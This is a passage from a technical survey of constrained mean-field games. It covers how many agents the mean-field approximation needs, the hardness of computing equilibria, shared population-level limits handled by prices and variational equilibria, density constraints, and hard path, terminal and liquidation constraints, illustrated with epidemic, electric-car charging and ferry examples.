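Under a cost limit, the approximation theorem multiplies the error e by 2 + (T + 1)rₘₐₓ/δ, where δ is the strict feasibility margin. When δ is small, halving it nearly doubles this factor. Keeping the same guarantee then takes about four times as many agents if e falls as 1/√N, and twice as many if it falls as 1/N. N must also be large enough that e ≤ δ.

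In the two-day epidemic, these are the approximate numbers of people needed to guarantee that nobody can gain more than 0.1 points:

| Risk limit γ0 | Margin δ | N from the general bound | N using the equilibrium multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 10,700 | 150 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 930,000 | 1,100 |

The requirement e ≤ δ determines the last figure. Without it, about 800 people would be enough. Even these numbers overstate how many are needed, since no one can gain from a permitted deviation here, but they show how much of the apparent need for agents comes from not knowing the multiplier.

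### A good approximation can be hard to compute

A large N is of little use if nobody can find the mean-field equilibrium. Yardim and colleagues show that the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with a table of payoffs. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. There are three results:

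- For some fixed accuracy, even finding a stationary distribution under a given policy is PPAD-complete.
- For some fixed accuracy, so is finding an equilibrium of a two-period game whose transitions ignore the population. The rewards in these games use only arithmetic, maxima and minima.
- If rewards are linear in the population, the two-period problem remains PPAD-complete when the required accuracy is part of the input. This leaves open an algorithm that is fast for moderate accuracy.

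The proof for linear rewards turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Half the agents start in the role of player 1 and half in the role of player 2. In the first period, each agent picks one of its role's strategies. In the second, it receives that strategy's average payoff against the strategies chosen by agents in the other role. An equilibrium of the mean-field game is then an equilibrium of the two-player game.

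Adding a constraint that never binds turns each of these games into a constrained one, so constrained equilibria are at least as hard to find as unconstrained ones. Guo and Laurière prove that finding an equilibrium is equivalent to solving an optimisation problem, so that problem is hard too, even though its constraints are simple and convex.

How hard an equilibrium is to compute is a separate problem from how many agents the approximation needs. In the two-period games whose transitions don't depend on the population, errors cannot build up, yet the equilibrium may be hard to find. In the six-state game, symmetry makes the equilibrium obvious, but the approximation needs an enormous N.

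### Agents who start in unusual states

A bound on the average gain says little about agents who start in rare states. For games without cost limits, Djete and Touzi, writing in January 2026, distinguish two stronger guarantees:

- In an ε-Nash equilibrium, as they define it, no agent can gain more than ε, whatever its initial state.
- In an (ε, θ)-Nash equilibrium, this holds for every agent that starts within a distance Nᶿ of the origin. (They write δ for θ.)

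The region covered by the weaker guarantee grows with N, so it eventually includes almost every agent. It leaves out agents with extreme initial states because one such agent can affect the whole population. Suppose payoffs depend on the average wealth of 10,000 traders. A trader with wealth 100 adds 0.01 to the average, but one with wealth 1,000,000 adds 100. The mean-field flow is then a poor guide for every trader, including the rich one.

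Djete and Touzi prove the weaker guarantee for any θ below 1/p, where p describes how strongly the model responds to extreme values (p = 1 in the wealth example). With p = 2, squared distances matter, so an agent at distance Nᶿ has a negligible effect only if N²ᶿ/N vanishes as N grows, which requires θ < 1/2. The stronger guarantee holds if the model is continuous in a distance that caps each agent's effect.

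Their theorems cover one-period games and games in continuous time, where a deviator may use every agent's initial state and all the random shocks so far. The other agents' actions depend only on their own initial states and shocks, so they do not react to the deviation. The theorems give no rate, so one cannot tell from them how large N must be.

Djete and Touzi note that their result adds nothing new when the state space is compact, as it is in every game with finitely many states. In that case, fixing where one agent starts changes the initial distribution by at most 2/N. The earlier proof then gives almost the same bound for every starting state that occurs with positive probability.

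With a cost limit, someone who starts infected may want to use the allowance meant for starting healthy. The multipliers still give a weaker guarantee from each starting state. An agent can raise its reward minus λ times its cost by only a small amount, so it can get a substantially higher reward only by incurring more cost.

### Judging a particular N

The general bounds are usually too loose to show whether, say, 500 agents are enough. Simulation is more useful once the mean-field game has been solved with small optimality and feasibility gaps.

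1. **Estimate the sensitivities.** Move 1% of the population from one state to another, run the flow forward under the equilibrium policy, and see whether the difference grows or fades. Repeat this for different states and times. Check also for kinks and steep slopes within about two standard deviations of the flow, since they make the error larger than a smooth approximation suggests.

2. **Measure the feasibility gap.** Simulate the game with N agents who all follow the mean-field policy. If their average costs exceed the thresholds by too much, add a margin as in the two-day epidemic.

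3. **Measure the gain from deviating.** Let one agent switch while the others keep the policy, and search for the best deviation that meets the thresholds in the N-agent game. Using the same random draws with and without the deviation makes a small gain easier to detect. The search may miss the best deviation, so the result is a lower estimate of ε1.

4. **Look beyond the average.** *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025), which groups agents that differ, first bounds the gain for an agent in each group and only then averages over all players. The average alone is not enough to establish a Nash guarantee, so measure the gain separately for each group. For games without cost limits, do the same for each starting state.

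5. **Change N.** If quadrupling N divides an error by four, it is falling as 1/N. If it only halves the error, the rate is 1/√N. An error that hardly changes may come from the solver, or from small differences that grow until they dominate the game.

*A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for one-period games without cost limits. It tracks the largest gain available to any agent while 20, 100 or 1,000 agents learn to play. With more agents, the final gain is smaller, but learning is slightly slower in most cases. With a cost limit, the comparison needs a second curve for the feasibility gap.

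## Limits shared by the whole population

When each agent has a limit on its own cost, the mean-field game approximates the finite game more closely as agents are added. Limits on the whole population, such as road capacity, the number of hospital beds or the total number of infections, are harder to approximate. In the finite game, each of the N agents can change the total slightly, so the limit restricts what each agent may do. In the mean-field game, a single agent cannot change the total at all, so nothing it does can break the limit.

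### Ten people under one limit

Suppose ten people live through the two-day epidemic, and the average of their risks of being infected on the second day must be at most 0.6. If person i goes out with probability αᵢ and S is the sum of these probabilities, the average risk among N people is

0.5 + (0.45/N²) (S + S² − Σ αᵢ²).

Going out more always raises a person's own reward, and it always raises the average risk. If the average is below 0.6, someone can therefore gain by going out more. If it is exactly 0.6, nobody can, because every profitable change would break the limit. So the equilibria are all the combinations of probabilities that use up the allowance exactly, and there are infinitely many. Here are two of them:

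| Equilibrium | People | Probability of going out | Own risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 0.444 | 0.600 | −1.878 |
| Unequal | 4 | 1 | 0.711 | −1.711 |
| | 1 | 0.691 | 0.656 | −1.810 |
| | 5 | 0 | 0.500 | −2.000 |

The unequal equilibrium has the higher average reward, −1.865, because it allows more outings, 4.69 on average instead of 4.44. Infections rise with the square of the number of people who are out, so a predictable number causes fewer infections than a random one with the same mean.

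In the mean-field game, this limit is a population-level constraint. Everyone then goes out for certain, 95% of people are infected, and the game has no equilibrium under the definition Hu and Lyu use, although every finite version has infinitely many.

### Why a margin does not help

Suppose 1,000 people all go out with the same probability, close to 0.47. If one of them goes out for certain instead, the average risk rises by about 0.00022. If one stays at home instead, it falls by about 0.0002. These two numbers determine what a deviator may do:

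- If the average risk is 0.5997 or lower, any one person may go out for certain, and gains about 0.15 points by doing so.
- If it is exactly 0.6, nobody may go out more.
- If it is 0.6003 or higher, no single person can bring it back to 0.6, so nobody has a feasible policy.

As N grows, the range between the case where an agent may take any action and the case where it may take none shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With a continuum of agents, this range disappears. As *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* describes, an agent may then take any action if the others respect the limit, and none if they do not.

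Under individual limits, a small margin was enough to make the mean-field policy comply, with little loss of reward. Under a shared limit, a margin of 0.001 among 1,000 people lets any one of them go out for certain without breaking the limit. The gain of 0.15 from doing so does not shrink as N grows, so the policy is not an approximate equilibrium with a small ε1. Without a margin, everyone goes out with probability 0.4714 and the average exceeds the limit by about 0.0001. A deviator would then have to cut back to about 0.21 to meet the limit, which loses reward, so ε1 is zero. Whether the policy counts as stable therefore depends on a very small difference in average risk.

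### Equilibria that happen to comply

Hu and Lyu's population-level equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the unconstrained game whose flow L has a total cost Σ cₜ(Lₜ) of at most γ0. If no unconstrained equilibrium meets this limit, no population-level equilibrium exists.

This result does not need strict feasibility, which would make the limit redundant. Strict feasibility requires a feasible policy against every flow, and because the cost here depends only on the flow, no flow could then exceed the limit.

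To look for such equilibria, Hu and Lyu remove the multipliers from their minimisation problem, CMFOMO, and minimise the sum of the four remaining terms. The minimum is zero exactly when an equilibrium exists. In the eleven-day epidemic, the sum fell quickly when the limit on the average fraction infected was 0.5 or more. It stayed higher for lower limits, which no equilibrium meets. A sum that stays above zero suggests, but does not prove, that no equilibrium exists, because an optimiser can also fail to reach zero when there is one.

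A population-level limit can help choose between equilibria. If a herd can gather safely in either of two places and one has room for only half the animals, gathering in the other is the equilibrium that satisfies the limit. But if every unconstrained equilibrium breaks the limit, no constrained equilibrium exists under this definition.

Hu and Lyu also connect these limits to individual ones. They call a population-level cost cᵖ and an individual cost cᵃ twinned if, for every flow L,

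Σ cᵖₜ(Lₜ) = Σ cᵃₜ(s, a, Lₜ) Lₜ(s, a),

with the left side summed over times and the right side over times, states and actions. The fraction of people infected and one person's probability of infection are such a pair. Every equilibrium under the population-level limit is then also an equilibrium under the individual one. The proof is short. If everyone follows π, one person's expected cost equals the population's, so π meets the individual limit. It was already the best of all policies, so it is also the best of the permitted ones.

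The converse is false, as the two-day epidemic with a limit of 0.6 shows.

### A common price

Economists usually handle a shared capacity by putting a price on it. In the finite game, the price comes from the multipliers. Suppose two people whose average risk must be at most 0.6 go out with probabilities 0.5 and 0.194, which puts them at the limit. This is an equilibrium, but if the limit were loosened slightly, person 1 could gain 1.48 points per unit of average risk and person 2 only 0.72.

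Rosen (1965) dealt with this multiplicity by defining normalized equilibria. The modeller gives each agent i a positive weight rᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, and keeps only the equilibria in which rᵢ times agent i's multiplier is the same for everyone. The pair above satisfies this condition with weights of about 0.33 and 0.67. In *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017) explain the weights as a way of splitting the burden of the constraint. They study aggregative games, in which the other agents affect each agent only through their average action. Every agent contributes equally to that average, so modellers usually choose equal weights, which give all agents the same multiplier.

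Equilibria with equal weights are called variational equilibria, after the inequality that defines them. Let x̄ᵢ be agent i's action and gᵢ the rate at which its reward rises with that action. The actions form a variational equilibrium if

Σ gᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ≤ 0

for every combination of actions x₁, …, x_N that respects the limit. An ordinary constrained Nash equilibrium has to withstand changes by one agent at a time. This condition also considers joint changes, in which one agent cuts back to make room for another.

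Here is a case where the condition works well. Each of N electric cars needs one unit of charge and splits it between the evening and the night. The price per unit in each period equals the average amount that cars charge then, and a unit of evening charging is worth an extra 0.4 points to the owner. The grid can carry an evening average of at most 0.6. Without this limit the average would be 0.7 in a large population. With it, and with more than five cars, any set of evening shares that averages 0.6 is a constrained Nash equilibrium. Car i, with share xᵢ, gains at a rate of

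0.2 − (2xᵢ − 1)/N

from more evening charging. The second term is there because a car that charges more in the evening pays more of the price increase it causes. The rate falls as xᵢ rises, so the only way for all cars to face the same price is for all of them to choose 0.6.

In the epidemic game with ten people, the equal and unequal equilibria in the table both have a common multiplier of 6.79, so requiring a common multiplier does not rule out either one. This happens because the set of permitted combinations is not convex. Averaging several unequal combinations makes the number of outings more random, which leads to more infections. In such a game, the variational inequality is a stricter condition than a common multiplier. The equal equilibrium fails it, because every outing has the same marginal value there and a joint move to the unequal equilibrium would allow more outings. The unequal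 equilibrium satisfies it, but so do the other 1,259 ways of assigning the same roles to the ten people, and the multiplier does not determine who should stay at home.

The unequal equilibrium can also be found without a price. The two-day epidemic has a potential function, and the unequal arrangement maximises it within the shared limit. Alatur and colleagues prove that any such maximiser is an equilibrium.

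*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) tests another approach that needs no common price. It adds a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as agents approach the limit, then improves their strategies by gradient ascent. In a routing game with two links of limited capacity, the largest gain from deviating fell to zero, and traffic stayed within capacity at every step, which is useful where even a temporary overload would be dangerous. But when every combination that uses up the allowance is an equilibrium, the approach does not provide a way to choose among them.

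### Why the multiplier must grow with N

In a large population of N people, one person going out for certain instead of staying at home raises the average risk by about 0.9ℓ/N, where ℓ is the fraction of people who are out. Half of this increase comes from that person's own extra risk, and half from the tiny extra risks to everyone else.

If the multiplier on the average is λ, the penalty for an outing is therefore 0.9ℓλ/N. To hold ℓ at 0.4714, this penalty must equal the 0.288 points that the outing is worth, so λ has to grow in proportion to N. In the equal equilibrium, λ is 6.79 for 10 people, 67.9 for 100 and 679 for 1,000. If λ stayed bounded, the penalty would vanish as N grew, and everyone would go out.

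Dividing λ by N gives a price that survives in the limit, about 0.68 points per infection. This is the multiplier for a limit on the total number of infections instead of the average. In the mean-field game with this price p, each person pays for their own risk and for the infections they cause. An outing is then worth

0.5 − 0.45ℓ − 0.9pℓ,

which is zero at ℓ = 0.4714 when p = 0.6785. If fewer people are out, everyone wants to go out, and if more are, everyone wants to stay at home. The priced game therefore has one equilibrium flow, and it meets the limit exactly. Hu and Lyu's population-level definition corresponds to a price of zero.

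The multiplier for a limit on each person's own risk was 1.357, exactly twice the shared limit's multiplier of about 0.68, because it applies only to that person's own infection. The two are not interchangeable. With a penalty of 0.68 for their own infections and none for other people's, about 66% of people would go out and the average risk would be 0.70.

In a longer epidemic, the two kinds of charge would also fall on different people. A healthy person who goes out infects nobody that day, while an infected person who goes out endangers others and delays their own recovery. Charging for harm to others would therefore keep more infected people at home, and the flow could differ from the one under individual limits.

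A price also restores the connection between the mean-field game and the finite game. Once agents pay for infections, no deviation is forbidden, so the theorem for games without limits applies to the priced game, and the most anyone can gain by deviating shrinks as N grows. Small errors in the price matter little. For example, at a price of 0.60, about half the people go out and the average risk is 0.615.

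### Error bounds for Nash and Wardrop equilibria

Traffic engineers have long used the Wardrop equilibrium, in which each driver ignores their own effect on congestion. Paccagnan and colleagues extend it to aggregative games with a shared limit and a finite number of agents. In their definition, a deviating agent treats the average as fixed when calculating its cost. It must still count its own small contribution toward the limit, so the limit continues to constrain individual deviations.

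They prove that every Wardrop equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium with

ε = 2RK/N,

where R is the largest size of any agent's action and K is the most that an agent's cost can change per unit of change in the average. The proof is one step. By changing its action, an agent moves the average by at most 2R/N, so ignoring this effect misjudges its cost by at most 2RK/N. Since the same limit applies to deviators in both definitions, there is no second tolerance: the agents meet it exactly. The theorem needs R and K to stay bounded as N grows. With 100 electric cars it gives an ε of 0.02.

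This error shrinks as 1/N because the games are static and deterministic and so have no sampling noise. The theorem does not cover an epidemic in which people's states change at random.

Paccagnan and colleagues also bound the distance between the two kinds of equilibrium. They do this for variational equilibria, and assume that the limit and each agent's cost are convex. They also need strong monotonicity: when the actions move from one combination to another, the marginal costs must move in the same direction, by at least a rate μ. Then the distance between the complete lists of actions is at most

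K/(μ√N).

If μ does not depend on N, this means that a typical agent's action differs by an amount of order 1/N. In the charging game, however, μ is only 1/N, because a car's own effect on the price is all that distinguishes one division of the evening charge from another. The bound is then √N, which is useless. For games of this type they have a separate bound on the average action,

√(2RK/(μₚN)),

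where μₚ measures how strongly prices rise with use. For 100 cars it is 0.14. The actual difference is zero, since both averages are 0.6.

If the shared limit is linear and leaves some slack, a variational equilibrium is equivalent to an equilibrium of the game in which every agent pays the same price per unit of the shared resource. The price is zero if there is capacity to spare. Paccagnan and colleagues use this equivalence to design an algorithm in which a central operator announces a price, waits for the agents to settle, then raises the price if they exceed the limit and lowers it if they do not. The operator only needs to measure total use, and the agents need not reveal their costs. They apply their results to car charging and to traffic in the German city of Oldenburg, with limits on access to some roads.

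### A continuum of agents

*Nonsmooth Aggregative Games* considers games with infinitely many agents, who may differ in their costs and possible actions. Since no single agent can affect the limit, the paper defines a variational Wardrop equilibrium using only joint changes in the agents' actions. The inequality is the same as before, with an integral over agents instead of a sum. Such an equilibrium exists if the game is monotone, which roughly means that agents dislike doing what many others do.

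The paper acknowledges that this is no longer an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. In the charging game, when the evening average is 0.6, an infinitesimal car would gain 0.2 points for each unit of charging it moved from night to evening, without affecting the shared limit. It would keep charging at night only if it faced a fee of 0.2 points per unit for evening charging.

The justification comes from a sequence of finite games in which each agent's influence on the total vanishes and the action sets, costs and shared limit approach those of the continuum. If the game is strongly monotone, the variational equilibria of the finite games converge to the variational equilibrium of the continuum game. The paper bounds the squared distance between these equilibria by a constant times the remaining differences between the games, so differences of order 1/N guarantee a distance of order at most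 1/√N. The theorem applies only to variational equilibria, and the finite games may have many other equilibria.

### Crowds with a maximum density

The same problem arises when people move through a space with a maximum density. Santambrogio (2011), in *A Modest Proposal for MFG with Density Constraints*, showed that an equilibrium cannot be defined just by requiring each person to plan a route that avoids places where the density ρ exceeds its maximum of 1. If the crowd respects the maximum, there are no such places, and one more person does not change the density, so the constraint rules out no route. People then plan as if there were no maximum, and nothing keeps the crowd below it.

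*First order Mean Field Games with density constraints* (Cardaliaguet, Mészáros and Santambrogio, 2015) describes the other half of the contradiction. If the density exceeded the maximum somewhere and being there carried an infinite cost, everyone would avoid the place and its density would be zero.

Santambrogio proposed borrowing the idea of pressure from models of fluids. A person who tries to move with velocity v actually moves with velocity v − ∇p, where p is the pressure and ∇p its gradient. The pressure is never negative, and it is zero wherever the crowd is below its maximum density. People take the pressure into account when they plan, and in equilibrium their combined movements must produce that same pressure. Santambrogio left open whether the resulting equations have a solution.

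Cardaliaguet and colleagues changed the model so that the pressure raises people's costs instead of physically pushing them. A person who passes through a full area pays an extra price β, like a road toll, and may pay another for ending up in one. Both prices are zero where there is room. Cardaliaguet and colleagues derive them by starting with games in which crowding above the maximum has a finite cost, then letting that cost go to infinity. The solution also minimises a single total cost over all crowd movements that respect the maximum, so β is again a multiplier.

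The toll along one person's path might be undefined, a difficulty that does not arise in games with finitely many states. At first, β is known only as a measure, which gives the total price over a region but not necessarily at a point, and a path is a curve with no volume. Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that β is an ordinary function regular enough to define the toll for almost every path, which gives a weak form of Nash equilibrium. Their proof works up to, but not including, the final time. *New estimates on the regularity of the pressure in density-constrained Mean Field Games* (2018) gives sharper results when the cost of movement is quadratic.

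### When one planner chooses for everyone

Shared limits are much easier to handle if nobody can deviate. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, consider a planner who chooses one policy for N agents to maximise their average reward, subject to a limit on their average cost. Their example is a budget for repairing many pieces of infrastructure after a disaster. The planner solves the problem for an infinite population (mean-field control), then applies the resulting policy to the N agents.

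The two problems permit different policies, and neither set contains the other. Mondal and colleagues get round this by tightening the limit in the mean-field problem by an amount G, of order 1/√N. They show that its best reward then lies, up to a small error, between the best rewards of two N-agent problems, one with the original limit and one with a limit tightened by 2G. These two are close to each other if some policy satisfies the original limit with a margin ζ. The resulting policy meets the N-agent limit exactly, and it earns at most

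2G′ + 4GM/(ζ(1 − ρ))

less than the best N-agent policy. Here G′ is the error in the reward, also of order 1/√N, M bounds the reward in one period and ρ is the discount factor. The theorem assumes that rewards, costs, transitions and policies are Lipschitz in the population distribution, that N is large enough, and that discounting is strong enough to outweigh the growth of errors over time.

A margin therefore works for the planner, although it failed in the game. Leaving part of the allowance unused reduces the planner's reward slightly, but no agent can use that part for itself.

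With a limit of 0.6 on average risk, the best common policy in a large population is again to go out with probability 0.4714. Loosening the limit would gain the planner only 0.18 points per infection, while selfish people must face a penalty of 0.68, because the planner already counts the harm that people do to each other. A limit of 0.8 doesn't affect the planner, who stays at the lower risk of 0.639 that is best for everyone. Selfish people facing a penalty just high enough to meet that limit reach a risk of 0.8 and are worse off.

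### Who enforces the limit?

Which definition to use depends on what would happen to an agent that tried to push the total over the limit.

If nothing would happen when the population broke the limit, Hu and Lyu's population-level definition is the right one. When no equilibrium exists under that definition, we should expect people to break the limit, though their behaviour may still settle.

The priced equilibrium is the better model if an authority can charge people for what they add to the total, as with tolls and electricity tariffs. The authority has to find the price and be able to observe what it charges for. Infections that one person causes to others are hard to trace, so in the epidemic it might charge about 0.288 points per outing instead. Everyone would then have −2 points, the same as if they stayed at home, although they earn −1.864 on average before paying. Returning the money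 in equal shares would make up the difference without changing anyone's choice, provided that people can be compensated in the units they pay in.

When charging is impossible or unacceptable, the authority can divide the total into personal limits. In the two-day epidemic, a limit of 0.6 on each person's own risk produces the same flow as the price. The personal limit also treats everyone alike, which the shared limit in the finite game does not guarantee.

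The finite game's definition forbids any deviation that would break the shared limit. This describes a gatekeeper who turns people away once the total is reached, which is realistic for a car park or a concert hall. Those who arrive first use the capacity, as in the equilibrium where four people always go out and five never do. For large N, the priced mean-field game predicts the total correctly in this case too, because close to 47% of people go out in every equilibrium of the N-person epidemic. It cannot predict which people go out, and someone who always does earns about 0.29 points more than someone who never does.

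## Constraints that must hold on every path

The approximation theorem covers limits on expected cost. Other limits, such as McMahan's anytime budgets, must hold on every path. For example, a vehicle must stay on the road, a trader may have to sell everything by the close of the market, and a firm may be able to invest only on certain dates.

We can write such a hard limit as a limit on expected cost by assigning a cost of 1 to every run that breaks it and setting the threshold to zero. The tolerance ε2 then bounds the probability of breaking the limit. But no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so strict feasibility fails and the theorem does not apply. The probability of breaking the limit may not shrink as N grows.

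Suppose a driver has to catch a ferry, and the trip takes 30 minutes plus 20 minutes times the fraction of people on the road. In the mean-field model that fraction is one half, so the driver leaves exactly 40 minutes before departure. If 10,000 people decide independently whether to drive, the trip time has a standard deviation of 6 seconds, and the driver misses the ferry almost half the time. With more people, the delays get shorter, but the driver still misses the ferry about as often. Leaving 20 seconds earlier cuts the probability to about 0.04%, but only leaving 50 minutes before departure eliminates the risk.

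Under a hard limit, the mean-field policy must remain admissible when the population deviates slightly from the mean-field flow. It always does if other agents cannot affect what an agent must do to comply. Most of the models below have this property, though few have a theorem for N agents.

### Staying inside a region

Cannarsa and Capuani (2017), in *Existence and uniqueness for Mean Field Games with state constraints*, study agents who move without noise in a bounded region with a smooth boundary. Each agent chooses its velocity at every moment. If γ(t) is its position and m(t) the distribution of everyone's positions, its path costs

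J(γ) = ∫ [ℓ(γ(t), γ′(t)) + F(γ(t), m(t))] dt + G(γ(T), m(T)),

where ℓ is the cost of moving, and F and G are costs that depend on the crowd.

Without a boundary, there is one optimal path from almost every starting point, so the agents' initial positions determine their paths. With a boundary, optimal paths can join and then split. Suppose people walk around a pond to one of two exits by the shortest route. Many reach the pond's edge at different points, follow it in the same direction and pass the same point P. The route to exit A leaves the edge at P, while the route to exit B continues along it. If the two routes are equally long from P, everyone who passes P has two optimal paths. These people may come from a large area, so we cannot ignore them as exceptions.

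The people following the edge occupy a curve, which has no area, so the population has no density there and the usual differential equation for the density no longer applies. Achdou, Mannucci and colleagues (2021) note in *Deterministic mean field games with control on the acceleration and state constraints* that such concentrations first appeared in macroeconomic applications, and that they can form even when the population starts spread over the region.

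Cannarsa and Capuani avoid both problems by describing the population with a probability measure η over whole paths. Every path must stay in the region, and the starting points must have the given initial distribution. The measure η determines m(t), and η is an equilibrium if every path in its support minimizes cost among the admissible paths from the same starting point. At P, the walkers can divide among the exits in any proportion. Under this definition, no agent wants to change plans after learning where it starts, whereas an agent might under a limit on average cost.

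Their existence proof applies Kakutani's theorem to measures over paths:

- Standing still is always admissible and has a bounded cost. Moving costs at least a multiple of the squared speed, minus a constant, so an optimal path cannot contain too much fast movement. The paths that respect this bound form a compact set, and so do the probability measures over them.
- A mixture of two measures that use only optimal paths also uses only optimal paths, so the best responses form a convex set.
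- If γ is an admissible path from x and another agent starts at a nearby point, shifting γ to that point and moving any part that falls outside back to the boundary gives an admissible path close to γ. This ensures that limits of optimal paths are optimal.

The last step serves the same purpose as slack did under expected-cost limits. Slack is unnecessary here because the admissible paths do not depend on the population. The theorem also assumes that F and G are continuous, and that ℓ is smooth, is convex in velocity, and grows quadratically with speed.

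For uniqueness, Cannarsa and Capuani use a form of Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition. For any two distributions m₁ and m₂, they require

∫ [F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂)] d(m₁ − m₂)(x) ≥ 0,

with equality only if F(x, m₁) = F(x, m₂) at every x, and the same for G. (The sign is the reverse of the earlier one because F and G are costs.) All equilibria then give every path the same cost. If the inequality for F is strict whenever m₁ and m₂ differ, the distribution of positions is also unique at every time, and G need only satisfy the inequality. The measure over paths may still not be unique. If two equally large groups of walkers reach P together, the first can take exit A and the second exit B, or the other way round, without changing m(t).

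Cannarsa and Capuani do not prove a result for N agents, but the short argument for transitions that do not depend on the population also applies here if each agent draws a starting point and path together from η, independently of the other agents. Each agent's path stays in the region whatever the others do, and the gain from deviating vanishes as N grows. Continuity of F and G alone does not give a rate of convergence.

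### Boundaries that are expensive to avoid

The shifting step can fail if agents cannot change their velocity instantly. In the model of Achdou and colleagues, agents choose their acceleration, at a cost of half its square per unit of time. An agent heading towards a wall at speed v from a distance d can stop by braking at a constant rate, which costs v³/(4d). The minimum cost of stopping in time is only slightly lower, at 2v³/(9d).

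An agent at rest beside the wall can stay inside at zero cost. But if an agent starts at distance d = v⁴ from the wall, moving toward it at speed v, the braking cost is 1/(4v), which goes to infinity as v and d approach zero. The cost is therefore unbounded among states near rest at the wall, and the optimal paths no longer form a compact set. Achdou and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the initial distribution avoids such states. The closed-graph step holds if v³/d tends to zero along any sequence of initial states that approaches the boundary with v positive. On a straight road, they can drop this restriction if the running cost does not favour leaving the road.

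These results concern the existence of equilibria and do not address finite games. In this model, the population does not affect an agent's motion, so a path from the mean-field equilibrium remains admissible in the N-agent game. If the population did affect motion, even a small unexpected disturbance near the boundary of the allowed region might take a great deal of control effort to correct.

Noise would eventually carry an agent out of any bounded region if the control did not counteract it. *Ergodic Mean Field Games of Controls with State Constraints* (Graber and Rosengartner, 2026) studies agents that must stay inside forever despite this noise while minimising their long-run average cost. In a game of controls, this cost depends on the joint distribution of all agents' positions and controls. At a small distance d from the boundary, the optimal control pushes the agent inwards with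 a strength proportional to 1/d. As d goes to zero, the value function goes to infinity and the density of agents falls to zero.

If the control cost is quadratic, the cost per unit time at a small distance d from the boundary grows like 1/d² while the density falls like d², so the average cost stays finite. Graber and Rosengartner prove that, under some technical conditions, a unique equilibrium exists if the dependence on the population is monotone and control costs grow at least quadratically.

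The announced results do not include a theorem for N agents. The equilibrium control keeps an agent inside the constraint set whatever the others do, so the difficulty in proving such a theorem would come from the costs. A few agents near the boundary use very large controls, which makes averages over the population noisy. In the quadratic case, the average squared control of N independent agents differs from its mean by an amount of order N^(−1/3), compared with N^(−1/2) for a quantity with finite variance. If costs depended on that average, the usual estimate would understate the error.

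### Ending in a required state

A terminal constraint restricts only an agent's final state. In *Mean field games with terminal state constraints* (June 2026), Campi, Di Persio and Vardanyan treat games in which this state must lie in a closed convex set. They choose the final state first and work back to the actions that produce it.

For example, suppose an investor with 100 must end with at least 90, and each share will rise or fall by 10. Holding h shares leads to 100 + 10h or 100 − 10h, so the investor can reach any pair of final amounts that averages 100. Choosing 110 and 90 means holding one share. The limit of 90 now applies directly to the amounts the investor chooses, and the initial wealth of 100 becomes the requirement that they average 100. In continuous time, a backward stochastic differential equation replaces this calculation. The method works only if agents can adjust their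 exposure to every source of noise.

Campi and colleagues derive optimality conditions for the general game. They prove that the resulting equations have a unique solution in a one-dimensional linear case without running costs.

In their model, the population can affect how an agent's state evolves, so the policy may fail the admissibility test. If the investor's return depends slightly on what others hold, trades that should lead to exactly 90 may lead to 89.99. Aiming higher makes this less likely but may not rule it out, as with the ferry. The investor could instead watch the others and adjust, but would then no longer be following the mean-field policy. Campi and colleagues say they expect the empirical distributions to converge, but they announce results only for the mean-field game.

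There is a theorem for N agents when each agent controls its own final state completely. Fu, Graewe and colleagues (2018), in *A Mean Field Game of Optimal Portfolio Liquidation*, consider traders who must sell their entire holdings by time T. A trader with remaining holding Xₜ who sells at rate ξₜ pays, per unit of time,

κμₜXₜ + ηξₜ² + λXₜ²,

where μₜ is the average selling rate. The first term is the loss in value of the remaining holding as everyone's sales push the price down. The second is the cost of selling quickly, and the third penalises the risk of selling slowly. The coefficients κ, η and λ may vary at random.

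The requirement X_T = 0 creates a singular terminal condition. If only the second term matters and η is constant, it is best to sell x shares at the constant rate x/s over the remaining time s, which costs ηx²/s. With η = 1 and time measured in days, selling one share costs 1 if a day remains and 24 if an hour remains. At time T, the cost of still holding anything is infinite, so we can't use the usual method of working backwards from a finite final cost.

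Fu and colleagues write the marginal cost of holding shares as AₜXₜ + Bₜ. As t approaches T, Aₜ goes to infinity like 1/(T − t) and Bₜ goes to zero. The equation for B therefore has a known final value, although some of its coefficients go to infinity. They prove that the mean-field game has a unique solution if the traders' effect on one another is weak enough.

They also prove that if all N traders use the mean-field policy, a trader with initial holding x can gain at most g(x)/√N by deviating, for some function g that does not depend on N. Their assumptions are:

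- The traders' initial holdings and private shocks are independent and identically distributed, and the same functions determine everyone's cost coefficients.
- A deviator must also sell everything, and the expected total of its squared selling rate must stay below a fixed bound that may depend on x.
- A deviator observes its own holding and shocks and the common market noise, but not the other traders' private shocks.

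The policy uses the same information and always sells exactly the trader's initial holding, so it meets the constraint exactly for every N. The argument still works with common noise because the average selling rate μ may depend on that noise.

The gain from deviating can be much smaller than this bound, because the others' average selling rate enters the cost linearly and sampling noise cancels. Suppose everyone starts with one share and T = 1, κ = 2, η = 1 and λ = 0. The mean-field selling rate is 1.58e⁻ᵗ, and a trader's cost is about 2.08. The best deviation in a game with N traders saves only 0.082/N², which is less than 0.00001 with 100 traders. Fiechtner and Blanchet's trading game also has an error of order 1/N².

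Fu and colleagues also replace the terminal constraint with a penalty of n times the square of the unsold holding. As n grows, the solutions approach the constrained one under extra assumptions on η, which hold if η is not random. If T = 1, η = 1 and there are no other costs, a trader who starts with one share ends with 1/(1 + n) of it unsold, or 1% if n is 99. This small violation occurs with probability 1, so bounding its size does not bound its probability.

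### Acting only at permitted times

Firms often cannot adjust their capacity whenever they like. In *Stationary Ergodic Mean-Field Games of Constrained Singular Controls*, Ferrari, Lempa and colleagues (October 2026) studied agents who can intervene only when a Poisson process jumps, so opportunities arrive at random, at a constant average rate that the agent cannot influence. "Singular" means that an intervention can make the state jump.

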